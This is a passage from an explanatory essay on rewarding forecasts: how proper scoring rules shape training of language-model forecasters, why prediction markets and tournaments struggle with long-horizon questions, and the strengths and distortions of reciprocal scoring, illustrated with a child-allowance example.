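Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, used this approach to compare five strictly proper rules. The first three authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose software generated the questions from news reports. One question was whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026, to be answered using only articles published by January 15. The data set had 8,041 yes-or-no questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days, and the researchers held back 965 for testing.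 They excluded any question they couldn't resolve unambiguously.

They trained copies of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with a version of GRPO, using eight forecasts per question and changing only the reward. The "spherical" score in the table divides q, the probability given to the actual outcome, by √(q² + (1 − q)²). The two beta scores come from different curves, one that bends mostly at low probabilities and one that bends mostly around 50%. Calibration error is the average difference between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across ten groups of forecasts, sorted by probability.

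| Reward | Brier loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta, around 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

The events occurred in 28.5% of the test questions, so always forecasting 28.5% would have given a Brier loss of 0.204. The original model's loss was 0.018 lower than this and the Brier-trained model's was 0.039 lower, so training more than doubled the advantage. Training did less to improve the model's ability to tell which events would occur. Given one event that occurred and one that didn't, the model gave the higher probability to the one that occurred 72.5% of the time before training and 75.1% after. Much of the gain therefore probably came from setting probabilities at a better level.

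The differences between rules are harder to interpret, since the main comparison used one training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and logarithmic runs, small differences in overall performance changed from run to run. But the weak result for the last rule has a plausible explanation. All five rules have the same best report, but they differ in how much they reduce the reward for departing from it. The last rule's curve is about 1,300 times flatter at 10% than at 50%, and most of the events were unlikely. Forecasts of 5% and 15% would therefore earn nearly the same reward, which leaves training with little to reinforce.

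The training algorithm can also change which report is best. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *ALPHABET* that GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation acts as another weight on the outcome, much like selective documentation. Suppose the true chance of an event is 10% and the model's forecasts cluster closely around 10%. Under the Brier rule, their scores are about nine times as spread out if the event occurs as if it doesn't. Dividing by the spread therefore gives cases where the event occurs about a ninth as much weight as cases where it doesn't. The formula in *ALPHABET* implies that training then pushes the model toward a forecast of about 1.2%. Subtracting the group average without dividing avoids this, and Turtel and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues trained their models that way. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, keeping the division worsened the model's probabilities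 but hardly changed how often the outcome it rated most likely was right.

Ye and colleagues also trained the model to look for its own evidence. They let it search a news archive at several dates before each event and scored every forecast against the outcome. They divide a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, the loss from evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, the loss from misjudging the evidence it did find. A proper score penalizes both. On questions from a later period, the model's Brier loss fell from 0.731 to 0.626, on a multi-outcome version of the score that runs from 0 to 2. When they gave one model's evidence to another, they found that both searching and judging had improved.

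*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from Lightning Rod Labs, reported a larger gain from a weaker starting point. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 5,120 questions with the logarithmic score as its reward. On 293 human-written Metaculus questions, its Brier loss fell from 0.247, barely better than always answering 50%, to 0.179. A Qwen model with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211 without this training.

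These experiments show that a developer can reward judgment under uncertainty, not just correct answers to exercises. But somebody still has to be able to resolve the questions. Chandak and colleagues had a language model write about 745,000 candidate questions from news articles, and a second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. A model trained on the fully filtered questions had better accuracy and a better Brier score than one trained on three times as much data, from which the researchers had removed only the questions that gave away their answers.

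The filtering may also create the bias in the safety-breach example. If newspapers report that something happened more reliably than that it didn't, the surviving questions will make events look too likely. In the comparison of five rules, 27% of the training questions resolved as Yes, but we can't tell from that figure what happened in the cases the researchers excluded. Chandak and colleagues started from articles that already contained the answers, so a question about who will be confirmed as prime minister by July 17 exists because someone was confirmed.

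### Whether calibration carries over to longer horizons

If a model learned good calibration from 90-day questions and kept it on fifty-year ones, resolvable questions could serve as practice for the allowance forecast. Some evidence suggests that calibration spreads beyond the training questions. Chandak and colleagues trained a model on news events, and its calibration also improved on SimpleQA and two sets of exam questions. Those questions cover different subjects, but they all have answers that people already know.

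For longer horizons, the researchers used questions with closing dates up to 2028 and checked whether the model's probabilities were consistent with each other, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 100%. In the detailed results, inconsistencies fell by 15% on one measure and 4% on another, although the main text reports larger improvements of 44% and 19%. The trained model did worse than the original on the check of events and their opposites. Consistency is also only a partial test, because a set of probabilities can be perfectly consistent and still be far too high.

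*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) tests price forecasts against real outcomes but does not test calibration. It compares two specially trained models with a general one, GLM-5.3, at short and long horizons. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Short horizons | Long horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, 8 billion parameters | 49.3 | 43.7 |
| Trained, 30 billion parameters | 56.4 | 52.3 |
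| GLM-5.3 | 48.9 | 57.4 |

GLM-5.3 faced the same questions as the trained models and did better on the distant ones, so the drop in the trained models' scores probably doesn't just mean that distant prices are harder to predict. The larger trained model led GLM-5.3 by 7.5 points at short horizons and trailed it by 5.1 at long ones. This shows that an advantage at short horizons can disappear at longer ones. It doesn't prove that the training failed to carry over, because GLM-5.3 differs from the trained models in more than its training on stocks.

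Models that forecast numerical series, such as electricity demand, have a related weakness. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that these models were consistently overconfident when they built a long forecast out of repeated short ones. The overconfidence fell steeply when they predicted further ahead in each step. Language models don't forecast elections this way, so the finding is only a parallel, but it is a reason to test long-horizon forecasts directly.

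None of these studies shows that calibration learned on questions that resolve within weeks carries over to questions that take decades. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), lists calibration on questions unlike those used in training as a need for future research. Developers could make a modest start with existing data by training a model only on questions that close within 30 days and testing it on those that close after 60.

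Even a good result there wouldn't show that a model can forecast fifty years ahead, because some habits that work over three months fail over fifty years. An upheaval with a 1% chance of happening each month has about a 3% chance within 90 days and a 99.8% chance within fifty years. The models that Turtel and colleagues trained gave low probabilities much more often than the original model did, which suited a set of questions where most of the events didn't happen. One model might learn to estimate monthly risks and combine them correctly, while another might learn only that dramatic changes seldom happen before the deadline. Both could score equally well on 90-day questions and then give opposite answers about the next fifty years.

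## Why forecasting platforms struggle to reward long-range accuracy

A sponsor could in principle pay for a fifty-year forecast about the child allowance by recording it today and applying a proper scoring rule once the outcome is clear, but existing forecasting platforms show why this seldom works. On Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, people state probabilities and earn scores, and some contests also offer cash prizes. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event occurs and nothing otherwise.

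### Waiting for the reward

If money can earn 5% a year, a $100 prize due in thirty years is worth about $23 today, and one due in fifty years is worth about $9. Like random annulment, a delay that shrinks every possible payment by the same proportion weakens the incentive to do research without changing the best report. If a sponsor paid $1,000 per unit of Brier loss avoided, reading the studies in the earlier example would earn a forecaster $90 on average. If that money arrived in fifty years, it would be worth less than $8 today.

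The sponsor could make up for the delay by investing the $90 now, which would grow to about $1,030 in fifty years. But the forecaster would also have to trust that the platform will survive, and Intrade, once a prominent prediction market, closed in 2013. If a platform has a 3% chance of closing each year, it has a 40% chance of lasting thirty years, which cuts the value of the thirty-year prize from $23 to about $9.

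Delay biases forecasts toward the answer that would arrive sooner. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, give the example of a question about whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. One highly ranked forecaster commented that a Yes would earn them a lot of points, while a No would probably take five years, by which time they wouldn't care. The weighting formula for annulled questions applies here too. Suppose a forecaster discounts future rewards at 5% a year, and a Yes would be rewarded at once but a No only after thirty years. If they believe the chance of Yes is 10%, they maximize their expected discounted reward by reporting about 32%.

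Slow results also make it hard for forecasters to learn. A forecaster who says 60% about events that happen 70% of the time would need about 80 resolved questions before the error clearly stood out from chance. Someone who answered two short-range questions a week could reach that number within a year, but with thirty-year questions, the first result would arrive near the end of their career.

### Locked money in prediction markets

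Suppose "Yes" costs 10 cents in a market on a thirty-year question, and the true chance is 2%. A trader who knows this can buy "No" for 90 cents and expect to get back 98 cents, a return of about 0.3% a year. The same 90 cents in bonds paying 4% would earn about $2 in interest over that time. The trader therefore has no financial reason to correct the price. Selling early doesn't help much, because the next buyer would also have to lock up money.

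The effect is stronger on one side of the market. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) explains this with an earlier model by the economist Werner Antweiler. If "Yes" costs 20 cents, a trader who thinks the price is two cents too low expects to gain 10% on a 20-cent stake. A trader who thinks it is two cents too high must stake 80 cents on "No" and expects to gain only 2.5%. More traders will therefore push low prices up than down, and high prices down than up, so long-range markets lean toward 50%. Maresca cites a study of 1,787 Intrade markets that found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points when contracts had more than 100 days to run.

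Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, studied how locking up money affects prices on Polymarket. In a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, "No" traded at around 96 cents for months. A buyer at that price would gain 4.2%, but only after locking up the money for most of the year, so the price doesn't show that traders believed there was a 4% chance he would return.

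To separate the effect of waiting from doubt about the outcome, the researchers looked at contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week and had not later reversed sharply. They used the highest prices of these contracts to estimate the return that traders demand for waiting, which averaged between 3% and 7% a year depending on the method. Near-certain contracts tended to be more underpriced the longer they had to run. Adjusting for this return removed 48% to 88% of that pattern. The upper figure may be too high, because some of the discount probably reflected doubt about the outcome.

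However, the correction hardly changed overall accuracy. The average Brier loss was 0.032 for prices within 30 days of settlement and 0.107 for those more than 180 days away. Correcting the longer-range prices for delay lowered their loss only to 0.106. Most of the difference must have another cause, probably that distant events are harder to predict, so paying traders to wait would solve only part of the problem.

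### Contests that reward exaggeration

Contests can encourage misreporting even when they use proper scores. Suppose twenty forecasters all think an event is 60% likely, and the one with the lowest Brier loss wins a prize. If they all report 60%, they tie and each has a 5% chance of winning. If one of them reports 70% instead, she beats the others if the event occurs, so her chance of winning rises to 60%. Her expected Brier loss rises only from 0.24 to 0.25. Witkowski, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) propose contests that award a single prize without creating this incentive.

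Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with five numerical questions, such as how many people a disease will infect. One forecaster knew the true odds and competed against thirty others who made errors. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, and 17.3% of the time when distorting the forecasts on two questions. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, the most successful strategy was to change the forecast closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. Skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached the top five less often than unskilled ones who got lucky.

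The incentive to exaggerate shrinks as a contest includes more questions. In the numerical contests, forecasters gained much less by distorting a single forecast once there were about ten questions. A contest can easily reach that number when questions resolve within weeks, but a long-range contest may have to award its prizes after only a few have resolved.

In 2021, Good Judgment Open also had a scoring flaw that rewarded exaggeration even without prizes. It averaged each forecaster's Brier losses over the time a question was actually open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as No. If the event happens, forecasts from the first two weeks determine the whole score, but if it doesn't, they determine only 2/52 of it. The best early report is therefore

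0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 74%

Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about this problem. It had raised the issue during an earlier tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, but other participants voted against a correction. Its private platform for its best forecasters already used a proper scoring rule.

Metaculus avoids this flaw, as in its Moon landing example, but it had to change how it divides prizes. Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler Fairer Tournament Scores* reports that one person sometimes won more than 90% of the prize money under the old system. Since March 2024, a forecaster's share has depended on the square of their total advantage over the other forecasters, and a negative total earns nothing. Sylvain, in *New Tournament Scoring*, calculates from past tournaments that the new rule reduces the winner's average share from 41% to 21%. Metaculus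 rejected simple proportional shares because they would have given everyone very little.

Squaring still gives some forecasters a reason to gamble. Someone with a total of zero can take an even bet that adds or subtracts 10 points without risk, because a negative total pays the same as a total of zero. For someone with 600 points, the same bet raises the expected square by only 0.03%, so even a small loss of accuracy would outweigh the gain. Metaculus calls the rule "effectively proper" for the top quarter of forecasters when there are enough independent questions. But it also uses the rule for very long tournaments with few resolved questions, where that condition is hardest to meet.

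Competition can also discourage people from explaining their forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading Metaculus forecaster who commented less after realizing that sharing information helped rivals. For the child allowance, a forecaster's reasons may be more useful than the probability, since other people can examine the reasons now. Tournaments can reward copying, too. According to Metaculus, a program that repeated the crowd's forecast would have come first in one tournament and won about 15% of the prize money. Metaculus now often hides the crowd's forecast when a tournament question opens.

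### Which questions get asked

Platforms have to choose questions they can resolve. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes this as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Short-range questions have clear answers but may matter little to a policymaker, while the most relevant questions may take decades to resolve.

Precise rules can also make a question less relevant. To gauge the risk of military conflict, an early Good Judgment tournament asked whether there would be a violent confrontation between China and a neighbor in the South China Sea. The rules counted any fatal clash between the countries, so the question resolved when a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer.

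Requiring forecasting questions to resolve cleanly can exclude many of them. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote 14,073 questions, mostly from news articles, and only 1,499 passed checks for quality, clarity, duplication and whether a machine could resolve them. A question needed the highest possible clarity rating to pass. The researchers had also asked for questions that would resolve within about three months.

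Even so, a human expert who checked 100 of the questions found three that needed annulment because the required data weren't available. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. The researchers estimate that about 4% of their questions needed annulment, compared with about 8% of questions on Metaculus. These rates mostly describe short-term questions, and data sources have much more time to disappear before a fifty-year question resolves.

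Traders also have to trust whoever decides the answer. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome, which becomes final after two hours if nobody objects. Disputes can go to a vote through UMA, an outside system for settling them. Someone who buys a thirty-year contract is therefore betting on both the event and how people will interpret the rules in thirty years.

### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

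Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed old forecasts for a grantmaking organization and learned little from them about long-range accuracy, although using them avoids the wait for new forecasts to come due. Many were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check, such as a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Two sources for the actual figure gave quite different numbers, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

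Most of the forecasters also gave no probabilities, so a reader can't tell a confident mistake from a cautious one. As far as Muehlhauser could find, nobody connected with even the best-known studies had gone back to check the forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, a much more rigorous forecasting study, mostly asked about events one to six months away.

The best direct evidence comes from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, forecasters gave probabilities that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that borders would change, over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose countries where change was plausible, so forecasters couldn't score well just by ruling out obviously unlikely events. The table gives average Brier losses over the three horizons.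 The last column shows the loss from giving every question the average frequency of change, a figure nobody could have known in advance.

| Questions | Specialists | Other forecasters | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Both groups forecast more accurately on both topics than if they had simply predicted the average frequency, so their forecasts contained information. Specialist knowledge helped with nuclear weapons but not with borders. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear status.

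These results rest on little data. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and just three countries changed nuclear status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also tested how different histories would have changed the scores. If Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, the specialists' lead would have been larger, but a nuclear war would have eliminated it. Forecasters had to choose probabilities in steps of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero, so the study can't show whether they could tell a 1% risk from a 4% risk.

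The forecasters answered anonymously, and most spent only about an hour on the nuclear questions, so a reward due 25 years later is unlikely to explain their accuracy. People may therefore have useful long-range judgment even when nobody pays them for it, although better incentives might have led these forecasters to do more research. The study gives some hope that people can forecast slow trends relevant to the child allowance, such as population aging. It doesn't test whether anyone can predict the allowance's effect, which depends on what would have happened without it.

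### Paying interest on locked money

Prediction markets can make it less costly to wait for a question to resolve by paying interest on positions. Kalshi began doing this in October 2024 and was paying 3.25% in early 2026. Polymarket began in September 2025, paying 4% on selected long-running markets.

Maresca tested the idea in 400 simulated markets, because few real markets that paid interest had run long enough to study. In each, ten traders played by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, bet on an event with a true probability of 5% or 95%. The traders' information was equally good whether the event was four days or two years away. Without interest, the longer wait increased the average pricing error by 0.72 percentage points, far less than the bias in the Intrade study. Paying interest removed about 83% of that increase and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the long-range markets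 from 17% to 62%.

The simulation suggests that interest mainly encourages people to take part, but it left out the risk of the platform failing. In the thirty-year example, 4% interest would raise the expected return on "No" from about 0.3% to about 4.3% a year. That is slightly better than a 4% bond, but a 0.3% yearly chance of losing everything in a platform collapse would cancel the advantage. Traders who could earn more in the stock market would still have reason to stay away. The interest also depends on the current value of the position, so a trader whose contracts fall from 50 cents to 25 earns half as much interest, even if the market is wrong.

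Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts traded closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket. This fits the idea that interest helps, but the platforms differ in too many other ways for it to be strong evidence. Polymarket's payments could also discourage traders from correcting prices in markets that pay no interest. Someone who holds both "Yes" and "No" can collect the 4% without taking a view on the event, and might then demand a higher return before trading in those markets.

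Polymarket also reduces how much money some trades lock up. In a three-way election, a trader who bets against both A and B receives at least $1 whoever wins, and $2 if C wins. Polymarket lets the trader exchange the two bets for $1 now and a bet on C. This works well for elections with many candidates, but a trader betting on a single yes-or-no question about the child allowance has nothing to exchange.

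### Rewarding part of the answer sooner

Another approach is to ask about short-run indicators of a long-run outcome. For the child allowance, these might include child poverty and school attendance over the next three years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest choosing indicators by how much they would change people's forecasts. If A is the indicator and X the long-run outcome, their measure is essentially

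evidence ratio = |average P(X if A) − average P(X if not A)| / average disagreement

Disagreement here means the standard deviation of people's forecasts, averaged over the cases where A happens and where it doesn't. In one illustration, A is an AI system scoring above 70% on a programming test by 2030, and X is global economic growth above 15% a year by 2045. Forecasters put the chance of X at 45% if A happens and 10% if it doesn't. Dividing that 35-point difference by a standard deviation of 10 points would give a ratio of 3.5. The ratio would be close to zero if A were the Boston Red Sox winning the World Series.

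A high ratio shows that forecasters think the indicator matters, but they may be wrong. Even if their estimates are right, most of the uncertainty may remain after the indicator is known. In the illustration, A has a 50% chance of happening, and learning whether it happened would lower the expected Brier loss on X only from 0.199 to 0.169. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that nobody yet knows how fast the link between indicators and outcomes weakens over time.

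Indicator questions also reward only the part of a judgment that can be checked. A forecaster can earn a score in 2030 for predicting the result of the programming test, but not for claiming that success on it makes rapid growth more likely. In the allowance example, forecasters would be rewarded for predicting school attendance in three years, but no one would score their judgment of how attendance relates to people's lives in fifty years.

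Partial resolution has a similar limit. Suppose a question asks when a country will abolish its child allowance. One forecaster gives a 20% chance of abolition by 2031, and another gives 5%. If the allowance still exists after that date, a platform can give them logarithmic scores of −0.22 and −0.05 for that part of the forecast and score the rest later. But two forecasters who both said 5% would get the same early score, even if one expected abolition by 2040 and the other expected the allowance to last until 2076.

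A chain of markets is meant to reward the whole forecast sooner. Traders today would bet on the price of a second market in 2036. Traders in that market would bet on the price of a third in 2046, and so on until a fifth market resolved on the actual outcome in 2076. No trader would wait more than ten years to be paid. If every price were an honest estimate, today's price would also be an honest estimate of the final outcome, because one's best guess of a future best guess about the outcome is the same as one's best guess about the outcome now.

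But small distortions can build up along the chain. Suppose the true chance is 2%, and locked-up money pulls each market's price a tenth of the way toward 50%. After five markets, today's price would be about 22%. Traders who expect a popular mistake to last beyond their own payout date might also profit by betting on it. Only the last market pays out on what actually happens, and if traders doubt that it will open, the chain rewards them only for predicting one another's opinions.

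## Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. Karger and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2021, tried to design it so that a forecaster's best prediction of other people's answers would also be her best estimate of the truth.

A tournament on the child allowance could work like this:

1. The organizer recruits forecasters who did well on earlier questions that resolved.
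2. She divides them at random into two teams that can't communicate with each other.
3. Each forecaster estimates how much the allowance will cut child poverty over fifty years. Members of the same team can share evidence and argue.
4. The organizer finds each team's median, the middle estimate when she lines them up in order.
5. She pays each forecaster according to how close his or her estimate is to the other team's median. The penalty grows with the square of the distance.

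Under reciprocal scoring, everyone can be paid as soon as both teams have answered. Quick feedback may also keep people working. *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting* (Mandal, Radanović and Parkes, 2020) notes that it is unclear whether scoring forecasters on outcomes keeps their attention on a question.

Suppose a forecaster reports f and the other team's median turns out to be M. Her expected penalty is

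(variance of M) + (f − expected M)²

The forecaster can't affect the variance, so she does best to report the median she expects from the other team. The algebra is the same as for the Brier score, but the organizer has replaced a question about the allowance's effect, which will take fifty years to resolve, with one about the other team's median, which can be resolved in days. An honest estimate of the allowance's effect earns the most only if the forecaster expects the other team's median to match it.

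The method also allows questions about policies nobody has tried. Karger and colleagues ask for two forecasts, one for the world as it is and one for a world where the government adopts the policy immediately and nothing else changes. This removes the problem in the mask example, where a mandate signaled that deaths were already high. But the forecast for the world as it is includes the chance that the government adopts the policy anyway. If child poverty would be 20% without the allowance and 15% with it, and there is a 40% chance of adoption, that forecast should be 18%. The two forecasts differ by 3 points, although the allowance's full effect is 5. A third forecast, for a world where the government doesn't adopt the policy, would recover the full effect.

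### More than one way to agree

In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice. To win, a reader should ignore her own taste and pick the faces she expects others to pick, knowing that they are doing the same. Any faces can win if enough readers expect them to.

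Karger and colleagues show the same danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without any effort, answer 100 million after a quick search, or build a serious model and answer 500 million. They share a large prize if all three give the same answer and get nothing otherwise. Agreeing on any of the three answers is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by switching alone. If Bob and Charlie both answer 0 and Anna builds the model and answers 500 million, all three lose the prize.

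Now suppose that Anna always does the careful work. Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group does, and they expect all careful forecasters to reach the same answer. They can then win only by doing the careful work too, so 500 million is the only equilibrium left, provided the prize is worth the effort.

Anna can remove the lazy equilibrium because the rule requires everyone to match. Karger and colleagues say that the result would hold even with a million forecasters, which is true under that rule. But they recommend paying by distance from the other team's median, which one diligent person hardly moves. If eleven members of a twelve-person team say 0 and Anna says 500 million, the median is still 0, so the other team does best by also saying 0. Removing the lazy equilibrium under this rule would take about half a team of forecasters like Anna. The method therefore depends on choosing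 forecasters who are nearly all diligent and who know this about one another.

### What happens to private evidence

The formal model in Karger and colleagues' paper drops the lazy answers and asks what a forecaster does with evidence she has gathered. Her payoff is

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here θ is the true value, f is her report and f̄ is the average of everyone's reports. The number α measures how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the prize for matching, and C(e) is the cost of effort e. Effort gives her a private estimate of θ that is right on average and more precise the harder she works.

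Let r be the share of her payoff that depends on matching, so r = π/(α + π). Her best report is then

f = (1 − r) × (her best estimate of θ) + r × (her best estimate of f̄)

In this model, the forecaster expects the average of the others' estimates to equal her own, because she knows only her private estimate and theirs also scatter around the truth. She therefore reports her estimate honestly however large r is, and a bigger prize makes her work harder.

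Karger and colleagues' result depends on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that forecasters consider every value of θ equally likely before doing any research. One of their examples for θ is the world's population in 2030. Under this assumption, a forecaster would start out thinking that 8 trillion people is as likely as 8 billion.

Real forecasters share a great deal of information before they start. To see what difference this makes, suppose they have a common prior, so that they all begin with the same estimate m. An honest forecaster would put weight w on her private estimate and 1 − w on m. Now suppose that, under reciprocal scoring, everyone puts weight k on private evidence instead. The average report will be kθ + (1 − k)m. Our forecaster's own best estimate of θ puts weight w on her private estimate, so her best guess of the average report puts weight k·w on it. Substituting both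 into the formula for f gives

k = (1 − r)w + r·k·w

and therefore

k = (1 − r)w / (1 − r·w)

Suppose the published studies lead everyone to expect that the allowance will cut child poverty by 10%, and one forecaster's own analysis points to 30%. Each forecaster knows that the others have read the published studies but doesn't know what the others' analyses found. With w = 0.5 and r = 0.9, the weight on private evidence falls from 0.50 to 0.09, so this forecaster's honest estimate is 20% but her best report is about 11.8%.

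| Honest weight on private evidence | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The last row is close to Karger and colleagues' assumption, and the distortion there is small unless the reward depends almost entirely on matching. In the first row, even a modest prize for matching keeps much of what people found out for themselves out of their forecasts. Collecting more forecasts wouldn't help, because everyone leans toward the same m. A language model rewarded only for agreement would correspond to r = 1, where the weight is zero.

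With a common prior, paying more for agreement can also make people work less when most of the evidence is already public. An error in the private estimate changes the report by k times the error, so the value of making that estimate slightly more precise is proportional to (α + π)k². Without a common prior, k is 1, and a prize large enough to make r = 0.9 makes extra research ten times as valuable as it would be with no prize. With a common prior and w = 0.5, the same prize cuts the value of extra research to about a third of its no-prize level. With w = 0.9, the prize nearly triples that value.

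The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin derived the same weighting in 2002 for people who want to match both the facts and each other. They showed that better public information can leave such people worse off as a group, because everyone relies on it too heavily. Waggoner and Chen reached a related result in 2014 for output agreement, a rule that pays two people more the closer their answers are. According to Karger and colleagues, Waggoner and Chen found that the rule's equilibrium elicits common knowledge, which is what both people know, both know that the other knows, and so on. Lehmann describes reciprocal scoring as output agreement in groups, so this result applies to it directly. An organizer who knew both k and m could infer the private evidence from the reports. Some of the peer prediction rules in the next section try to correct for popular answers.

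### A trial on questions that resolved

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested how well matching works as an incentive. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, and analyzed forecasts from 1,284 of them. The ten questions were all about June 30, a few weeks away, and included the price of oil, the temperature in Central Park and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. For each question, participants gave five numbers, ranging from a value they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below to one they thought it had a 95% chance of falling below.

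The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. They told 423 people that the five whose forecasts came closest to the outcomes would each win $100. They offered 428 people the same prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, people who had finished in the top 2% in earlier tournaments. The remaining 433 were a control group, whose prizes went to people drawn at random.

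The main measure was the squared error of each person's middle forecast, scaled so that the control group's average was zero. Lower scores are better. The second measure used all five numbers.

| Group | Median error, middle forecast | Median error, all five numbers | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
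| Scored on the panel's forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On the middle forecast, the people paid to match the panel did almost exactly as well as those paid for accuracy (p = 0.40), and clearly better than the control group. Across all five numbers, they did worse than the people paid for accuracy (p = 0.03) and improved on the control group by about two thirds as much.

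The second result may be due more to the measure than to the forecasters. The researchers added up the squared distances between the outcome and each of the five numbers. A forecaster minimizes that sum by giving her average expectation five times, so the measure penalizes anyone who honestly reports a wide range. The group scored on outcomes typically gave a narrower range on eight of the ten questions and an equally wide one on the other two. We can't tell from this measure whether their ranges were better or just narrower.

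The trial gives good evidence that people will work about as hard to match an expert panel as to match reality, but weaker evidence that the payment caused this, because the groups' instructions also differed. The matching group was told that superforecasters are very accurate and that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The control group was told to answer as if a friend had asked for their opinion. A group given the advice about accuracy but a prize awarded at random would have shown how much the payment added.

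The trial also left out the reciprocal part of the method. The superforecasters were competing for a prize based on the outcomes, so they had a reason to be accurate, and the participants only had to predict the superforecasters' forecasts. Lehmann considers this much closer to proxy scoring, which scores people against a good estimate of the truth, than to reciprocal scoring. No one could have rewarded the panel based on outcomes for a question about the next fifty years. If the panel members were instead paid only to match one another, the beauty contest problem would return.

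### Thirteen responses to COVID-19

The second study by Karger and colleagues used the full method on questions with no observable answer. In the summer of 2020 they recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records. The forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how many would die if the country immediately adopted each of eleven single policies and two bundles of policies. They worked alone for the first four days of the two-week tournament, after which they could see their own team's forecasts and discuss them on message boards. Their bonus depended on the squared distance between their forecasts and the other team's medians.

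These are the median estimates for some of the options:

| Policy | Deaths avoided in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Mask mandate, stay-at-home order and free masks together | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,250 |
| Mask mandate | 20,750 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 |
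| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 |

The answers were sensible in some ways that are easy to check. The separate estimates for the three policies in the first row add up to 64,750, so forecasters expected the policies to overlap. They also expected a vaccine prize to have no effect in 2020, when no prize could have sped up the leading vaccines by much.

The two teams' rankings of the options agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gives stable estimates. But both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news stories, and the forecasters were paid to agree. The formula for k predicts close agreement under these conditions, whether or not the teams' shared view is right.

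The researchers also compared the forecasters' ranking with later research. A study of 114 regions in Europe found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools. Both findings fit the forecasts. But the forecasters ranked stay-at-home orders above every other single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for them. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most that American states imposed.

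Even a perfect match would be hard to interpret. Astral Codex Ten's 2021 blog post about the method, *Mantic Monday 11/15*, notes that forecasters could match the best paper on the subject by finding it and copying its results. That could still be useful to a government that wants a quick summary of the evidence, but it wouldn't show that the method produces judgment beyond what is already published.

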